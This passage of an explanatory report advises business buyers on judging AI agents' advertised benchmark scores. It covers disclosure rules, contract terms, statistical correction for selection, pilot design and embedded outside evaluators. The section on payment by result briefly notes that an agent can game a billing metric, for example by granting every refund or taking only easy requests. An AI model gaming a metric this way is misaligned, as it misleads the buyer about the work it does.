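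### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to publish accuracy figures. These systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Most coding agents and trading agents fall outside this category.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level and the metrics they used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including test reports, for regulators to inspect.

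This would address the problem in the Workado case more directly than a general ban on deception. If the provider had to declare that its detector was 98% accurate on academic writing and 53% accurate on other text, buyers could see which figure applied to their work. But the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, and the declared figure still comes from the provider's own tests rather than the buyer's data.

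The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. A buyer should check the current start date for the type of system before counting on a declaration.

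### Who gets to see the evidence

| Rule | Evidence the seller must have | What the seller must show |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Marketing Rule | Reason to believe it can substantiate factual claims | Criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations |
| CFTC Rule 4.41 | No particular test of the simulated results | A standard warning |
| FINRA's amended rule | A sound basis, and records of the projection's source | Criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations |
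| FTC substantiation | A reasonable basis before making the claim | Usually nothing, unless the FTC investigates |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test results in the technical documentation | Accuracy levels and metrics |

None of these rules expressly requires sellers to tell buyers how many trials they ran. The FTC's standard covers the widest range of products, but buyers learn the least under it because vendors can keep their evidence private. The EU duty requires vendors to tell buyers more, but it applies to far fewer systems.

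The securities cases against Nate and Presto wouldn't have helped a customer either, because they concerned statements to investors. The FTC can act for business customers, as it did for Air AI's buyers and the schools that used Evolv's scanners, but a buyer can't sue under the FTC Act. The Supreme Court explained in 2014 that the main federal false-advertising statute protects competitors, not a business that a supplier has misled into buying an inferior product. Some state laws give businesses more protection, but a buyer usually has to rely on its contract or prove fraud.

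### When the contract disclaims results

Suppose a vendor claims in a sales presentation that its service agent resolves 80% of customer requests. Under the contract, the vendor supplies the agent "as is" and its liability is limited to one year's fees. The contract also states that it replaces all earlier statements. The agent then resolves 60% of requests.

In the US, a specific factual claim can become a warranty if it forms part of the deal, while vague praise such as "world-class" usually can't. The 80% claim is specific enough. But a clause saying the written contract is the whole agreement can stop the buyer from relying on a sales presentation, and the words "as is" usually remove the unwritten warranties the law would otherwise add. Courts also disagree about how far sale-of-goods law applies to online software.

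Liability for fraud is harder to disclaim. If the vendor knew that the 80% figure was false, a general clause stating that the contract is the entire agreement often won't protect it. A more specific clause, in which the buyer agrees that it didn't rely on any statements outside the contract, may protect the vendor in some states, especially if both sides had lawyers. If the vendor honestly believed a figure that selection or leakage had inflated, the buyer will struggle to prove fraud.

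A liability cap can limit what a buyer recovers even after winning a claim. If an agent costs $120,000 a year and its mistakes cause a $500,000 loss, a cap of one year's fees could leave the buyer to bear $380,000. Courts may refuse to enforce a cap in cases of fraud or other serious misconduct.

Clients of investment advisers have more protection than businesses buying AI agents because they can't sign away their rights under the Investment Advisers Act. The SEC's case against Titan was partly about contract clauses that gave clients the false impression that they had waived those rights. A business buying an AI agent can give up many of its protections by signing the vendor's standard terms, so it should treat an advertised score as unenforceable unless the contract includes it. Some vendors will agree to add performance terms.

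### Extending the rules to AI benchmarks

The best argument for applying backtest rules to benchmark scores is that selection inflates benchmark scores in the same way it inflates backtest results. Disclosure would also take little work, since a vendor that keeps proper test logs already has the information, and it would help honest vendors whose competitors now don't disclose it.

The general ban on deception works when a claim is false or plainly too broad, as the FTC alleged in the Workado case. It works less well against a score that is accurate but carefully selected, because such a score is harder to challenge. The FTC also usually acts only after customers have paid.

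Unlike a backtest, a benchmark run uses the actual product, even if the tasks are artificial. A buyer can often try that product on its own work within weeks, while an investor may have to wait years to find out whether a trading strategy works. Business software also rarely puts a family's savings at risk, so there is less reason to keep imperfect evidence from buyers.

Some parts of the investment rules would work badly for autonomous systems. If vendors could show benchmark scores only to sophisticated buyers, small businesses would lose one of the few ways to compare products and might rely more on demonstrations, which are usually worse evidence. A standard warning would do less harm, but it would soon appear beside every score, and buyers would learn nothing from it about any particular one.

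Regulators would also struggle to keep up with changes in benchmarks. FINRA first suggested relaxing its ban on projections in February 2017, and the SEC approved the final rule change more than nine years later. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and stopped recommending the replacement within months. A rule that named approved benchmarks could easily require vendors to report scores that experts no longer trusted.

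A disclosure rule that didn't name benchmarks would avoid most of these problems. It could require any vendor that advertises a score to state the model version and harness used, the number of attempts allowed, the cost of each task, and the number of configurations tried. That would give buyers more useful information than the Marketing Rule gives investors about backtests, without restricting who can see the scores.

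Such a rule would still depend on vendors counting their trials honestly, including those that AI agents ran by themselves. A regulator could require vendors to keep automatic logs of every run, much as the FTC now requires Workado to keep its test data, and could inspect the logs after a complaint. The logs would make it much harder for a vendor to present the best of 100 runs as the only one, though they wouldn't prove that a product will work for a particular buyer.

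## How a buyer can estimate performance in use

Even without a disclosure law, a buyer can ask the vendor for the missing information and test the product on its own work before signing. Suppose a company that receives 10,000 customer requests a month is considering a service agent. The vendor reports that the agent resolved 90 of 100 test requests. When the company asks, the vendor adds that this was the best result from 20 configurations.

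### What the 90% is worth

Suppose all 20 configurations would resolve 83% of such requests in the long run. The standard error of a score on 100 requests is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points. By the expected-best formula for backtests, the best of 20 independent scores should be about 1.9 standard errors, or 7 points, above the average, which makes it about 90%.

The inflation is probably smaller than that, because a vendor would normally run every configuration on the same tasks. Some requests are easy for all the configurations and others too hard for any, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Suppose every configuration resolves 76 of the 100 requests, none resolves another 10, and each has an even chance on each of the remaining 14. The average is still 83%, but luck now affects only 14 requests and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. The best of the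 20 would score about 86% or 87%, so selection adds about 3.5 points instead of 7.

Using the same tasks for all 20 scores doesn't correct for luck in the choice of tasks. If the 100 requests happen to be easy, all 20 scores are too high by a similar amount, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the error.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This applies to any choice based on estimates, not just those based on backtests. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average.

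The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the others, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) later found an error in their simulation and corrected some of their figures on this effect, but the pattern remained.

Their remedy is to start from a prior, meaning what the buyer would expect before seeing the estimate, and to move towards the estimate only as far as its accuracy justifies. Statisticians call this shrinkage, since it shrinks the distance between the estimate and the prior:

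adjusted estimate = prior + w × (reported score − prior)

The weight w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It is close to 0 when the options' true values hardly differ, which keeps the adjusted estimate near the prior, and close to 1 when the test is very accurate.

If a vendor discloses all 20 scores, the buyer can make a first estimate. Suppose the scores average 82% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, or a variance of about 20. Luck alone would produce a variance of about 15 on 100 independent requests. The remaining 5 reflects real differences between the configurations, so w is 5/20, or a quarter. The winner scored 8 points above the average, and adding a quarter of that lead to the average gives an adjusted score of 84%.

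This method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, estimates the prior from the options themselves. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions a paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that used it for the same problem. In this example, the method probably shrinks the score too much, because shared tasks reduce the part of the spread that comes from luck. Rerunning a few configurations would show how much luck affects the scores. Subtracting the 3.5 or 7 points from above as well would correct for the selection twice.

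The 84% still applies only to the vendor's test requests. Suppose the buyer learns from other companies that similar agents resolve 70% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It also guesses that a vendor's corrected score typically differs from the customer's result by about 10 points in either direction. The two variances are equal, so w is a half and the estimate is 77%. If the buyer allowed for an error of 20 points instead, the estimate would be about 73%.

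Choosing the prior is the weakest step. A pessimistic buyer can end up rejecting an excellent product, and an enthusiastic one can pick a prior that leaves the vendor's claim almost unchanged. Smith and Winkler call their method "disciplined skepticism", and the discipline comes mostly from writing the prior down before seeing the score. Disagreements about the prior matter less once the buyer has its own data.

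### Designing a pilot

The company decides to test the agent on 60 requests from its own records. Someone with no stake in the outcome should draw them at random from all the requests of the past few months, including the ones that customers reopened or that took staff a week. If a manager picks "typical" examples, the sample will probably lean towards requests that are easy to describe. The agent should see each request as it was when it arrived. If the file still contains an employee's later note or a record of the refund, the agent can copy the answer, which is the same kind of leak that affects backtests.

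The vendor shouldn't see the requests before the test. If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can read them once the test starts, so the company should draw new ones for any later test. It should also run the test in a copy of its systems, where a mistaken refund costs nothing.

Before the first run, both sides should write down the model, instructions, tools, effort setting and number of attempts allowed. If the vendor changes any of these during the test, the count of runs starts again. Both sides should also agree on the result that would justify a purchase. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) also recommends a baseline before launch, written measures of success and a named person responsible for redesigning the work. Her evidence comes from one of her own clients, an eye-care practice that cut its administrative overhead by 35%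 within 60 days. The practice trained its staff and integrated its systems at the same time, so a comparison with the baseline can't show how much of the reduction came from the AI.

The company can mix the agent's finished work with employees' work on similar requests, remove anything that shows who did it, and ask graders whether they would accept each piece. The human work provides a baseline, as it did in METR's study of maintainers. If the graders accept 85% of the human work, the company should compare the agent's acceptance rate with 85%, not 100%. Having two people grade some of the same items shows how much the grades depend on individual taste.

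The company should count every attempt, including timeouts, crashes and refusals. Suppose the agent resolves 42 of the 60 requests, or 70%. If the vendor could then exclude eight of the 18 failures as out of scope, the score would rise to 42 out of 52, or 81%. Some requests may really be out of scope, but the company should exclude them before anyone knows which requests the agent failed. If the company needs the agent to be consistent, it should also repeat some requests and report pass^k.

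The pilot's 42 successes in 60 runs give a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. That range excludes both the advertised 90% and the 83% that selection alone could have explained, but it is too wide to show whether the agent is better than a rival that resolves 65%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take roughly 320 requests.

The company can combine the pilot result with its earlier estimate. The earlier estimate of 77% had a standard error of about 7 points, and the pilot's 70% has one of about 6. Weighting each by its precision gives 73%, with a plausible range of 64% to 82%. The company should plan for about 2,700 requests a month to reach its staff, rather than the 1,000 it would expect from the vendor's figure.

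A buyer can compare two products with fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones. Suppose one agent resolves 42 of 60 requests and a rival resolves 50. If each agent handled a different set of requests, the difference of eight could easily be luck. But suppose both handled the same 60 and their results differed on only ten, with the rival succeeding on nine of those and the first agent on one. If the agents were equally good, a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

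### Running alongside staff

Old records can't show how an agent performs on this month's requests, so the next step is to run it on live requests without letting it act. In shadow mode, the agent receives each request when an employee does and decides what it would do. The software stores that decision and hides it from the employee, who handles the request as usual. Mass General Brigham tested the sepsis model this way.

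Someone then has to compare the two decisions without assuming that the employee was right. If the agent and the staff each make the correct decision 90% of the time, independently, both will be right in 81% of cases. A company that counts every disagreement as the agent's error could therefore put the agent's success rate at 81% instead of 90%. A third person should review the disagreements without knowing who made which decision, and also check some of the agreements, because both can make the same mistake.

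Shadow mode collects evidence quickly. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent could process 3,000 in about nine days. If careful checking found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the serious error rate at no more than about one in 1,000. However, shadow mode tests only the agent's first decision on each request. Customers can't reply because they never receive its messages, so the company can't see whether the agent would still respond sensibly when a customer argues, lies or changes the subject, as Anthropic's employees did with Claudius.

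A staged release fills that gap while limiting the damage from failures. The company might first let the agent draft replies for employees to approve, then let it handle a random 10% of requests by itself with a cap on refunds, and then give it more. The 10% should be random because success on the easiest requests is weak evidence of success on the rest. In one month at that stage, the agent would handle 1,000 requests, which gives the company about a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 requests.

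The company should decide in advance when it will stop using the system. If it expects 30% of requests to fail, it should see about 60 failures in the first 200. If that estimate is right, 75 or more failures would occur only about 1% of the time, so 75 would be a reasonable point to pause. Without a limit like this, people who championed the purchase can explain away each bad week. Sweeney describes sponsors who defend their choice while the cost of switching rises.

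### What to request from the vendor

The vendor holds some information that no pilot can produce, and each item helps with a different cause of the gap.

| Request | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Number of configurations tried, with every score | Selection inflation |
| All benchmarks run, and a random sample of passed and failed work | Selective reporting and lenient grading |
| Every human action during tests and live use, and who took it | Hidden workers |
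| Training cutoff of the model, and the dates of the test tasks | Leakage |
| Cost and time per task, including retries and failures | Extra effort behind the score, and costs left out of it |
| Results from all live customers, including former ones | Conditions that differ from the test |

The buyer should ask for the number of scored runs and what changed between them, because a vendor can truthfully answer that it tested three models without mentioning that it tried seven prompts on each. A vendor that builds on another company's model may know no more about the model's training cutoff than that company has announced.

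The live record should include former customers, because satisfied customers are more likely to stay and counting only them inflates the average. Suppose 40 companies installed the agent, and the 25 that still use it have an average resolution rate of 80%. If the 15 that left averaged 50%, the average for all 40 was about 69%. That is the better estimate for a new customer, which doesn't know which group it will join.

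A vendor with a good product may still be unable or unwilling to answer a buyer's questions. A small vendor may not have kept logs, and other customers' results may be confidential. But combined results without customer names would reveal little about any customer, and a vendor that can't say how many configurations it tried doesn't know how inflated its score is. The buyer should put the vendor's important answers in the contract.

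### Payment by accepted result

A buyer can use payment terms to infer how well a vendor expects its product to perform. Suppose a vendor spends $0.80 to process each request and offers to charge $2 only for those its agent resolves. The vendor will make money if the agent resolves more than 40% of requests. The buyer can therefore infer that the vendor expects a rate above 40%, but not how far above.

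A buyer can learn more by offering the vendor a choice between $2 per resolved request and a flat fee of $1.50 per request. The two options pay the vendor equally if it resolves 75% of requests. A vendor that believed its claimed rate of 90% would expect to earn $1.80 per request under the first option, so insisting on the flat fee suggests that it expects to resolve less than 75% of this customer's requests. It could also insist because it needs predictable income, or because it worries that the customer's records are a mess or that the customer will reject good work to avoid paying.

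Sweeney proposes a contract that covers the vendor's costs and ties part of its payment to agreed results. This reduces the vendor's risk, but it also makes the vendor's acceptance of a target weaker evidence that the system will meet it, because a vendor sure of covering its costs can accept a target it doubts it will reach.

The definition of a result is the easiest part of a contract for a vendor to game. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, resolves 600 and passes 250 to staff, and the other 150 customers give up. If the contract counts a request as resolved when the customer doesn't write again within three days, the vendor can bill for 750, including the customers who gave up. An agent can also please customers by granting every refund, or take only the easy requests and leave staff with the harder ones. A buyer can limit this by grading a random sample of the billed results, cancelling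 the charge if a customer returns with the same problem within a month, and tracking refunds and handovers separately.

A warranty is weak evidence of performance if the vendor loses little by missing the target. If the vendor guarantees 80% and offers a 10% credit on an annual fee of $120,000, missing the target costs it $12,000. A vendor that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of missing would lose only $4,000 on average, which it may accept to close the sale. A vendor that offered a right to cancel with a refund would show more confidence. Either remedy is weak if the vendor measures its own performance or can blame any failure on the customer's data.

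An insurance premium gives a buyer a risk estimate from a third party with its own money at stake. If an insurer charges $2,000 a year to cover a $100,000 loss, it presumably puts the chance of paying out in a given year below 2%. But that estimate covers only the losses included in the policy, and an insurer with few past claims to study may be guessing. The policy may also exclude the worst cases, such as a faulty update that causes losses at thousands of customers on the same day. A policy against rare disasters doesn't help with ordinary failures, such as an agent resolving 60% of requests instead of 80%.

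### Outside evaluators

Buyers would benefit from someone independent who can see the vendor's records. Two leading AI companies began letting outsiders work inside them in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what falls within them.

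The first results show how much those terms matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

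METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but argues that those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that could publish only favourable findings would be much less useful to a buyer.

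OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
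- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, due to start in early December, for which Transluce takes no payment. It can study at least one internal model but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within the agreed access.
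- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay can protect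 users from an unfixed fault, but a buyer may sign a contract before learning of it.

Who pays for embedded evaluation is also unsettled, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has more to lose from a damning report than a nonprofit does.

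The bigger limitation for a company buying a service agent is that these evaluators don't measure how many customer requests a product resolves. OpenAI's first assessments concern the alignment and safeguards of models during training and internal use. The product may also use one of these models inside another vendor's software. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in October that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of its harness, the software built around it. A good report on the model is therefore useful evidence about some safety claims, but it can't replace a pilot of the product.

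If a vendor cites an evaluator that it hired to test its own product, the buyer should find out who paid, which version the evaluator tested, what access the vendor refused, and whether the evaluator could have published a bad result.

### Where a pilot can go wrong

A system can be overfitted to a pilot just as it can to a backtest. If the vendor's engineers spend two weeks fixing each failure among the 60 requests and then run the same 60 again, the new score is in-sample. The company can let them make the fixes, which may be real improvements, but it should have a second set of 60 requests that the engineers haven't seen.

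Buyers also create selection inflation when they choose the vendor with the best pilot score. If five vendors' agents would all resolve 70% of requests in the long run, the best of the five pilots should come out at about 77% if their errors are independent. The buyer would then see the winner perform worse than it did in the pilot, even though no vendor exaggerated. The buyer can correct for this by shrinking the winner's score towards the average of all five, or by testing the winner again on new requests.

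A pilot this small can reveal little about rare failures. If none of the 60 requests ends in a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, or 500 serious errors a month at this company. Limits on what the agent can do, such as the cap on refunds, protect the company more than a longer pilot would. Sweeney also warns that a flaw can stay small in a controlled pilot and then multiply when one bad input feeds several connected systems.

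The vendor may also replace the model after the sale. A contract can require notice of changes and let the buyer keep the old version while it tests the new one. If an update lowered the true resolution rate from 70% to 60%, a buyer who repeated a 60-request pilot and compared the results with the original would detect the drop only about 20% of the time. A buyer who graded 400 live requests a month and compared each month with the last would detect it about 85% of the time.
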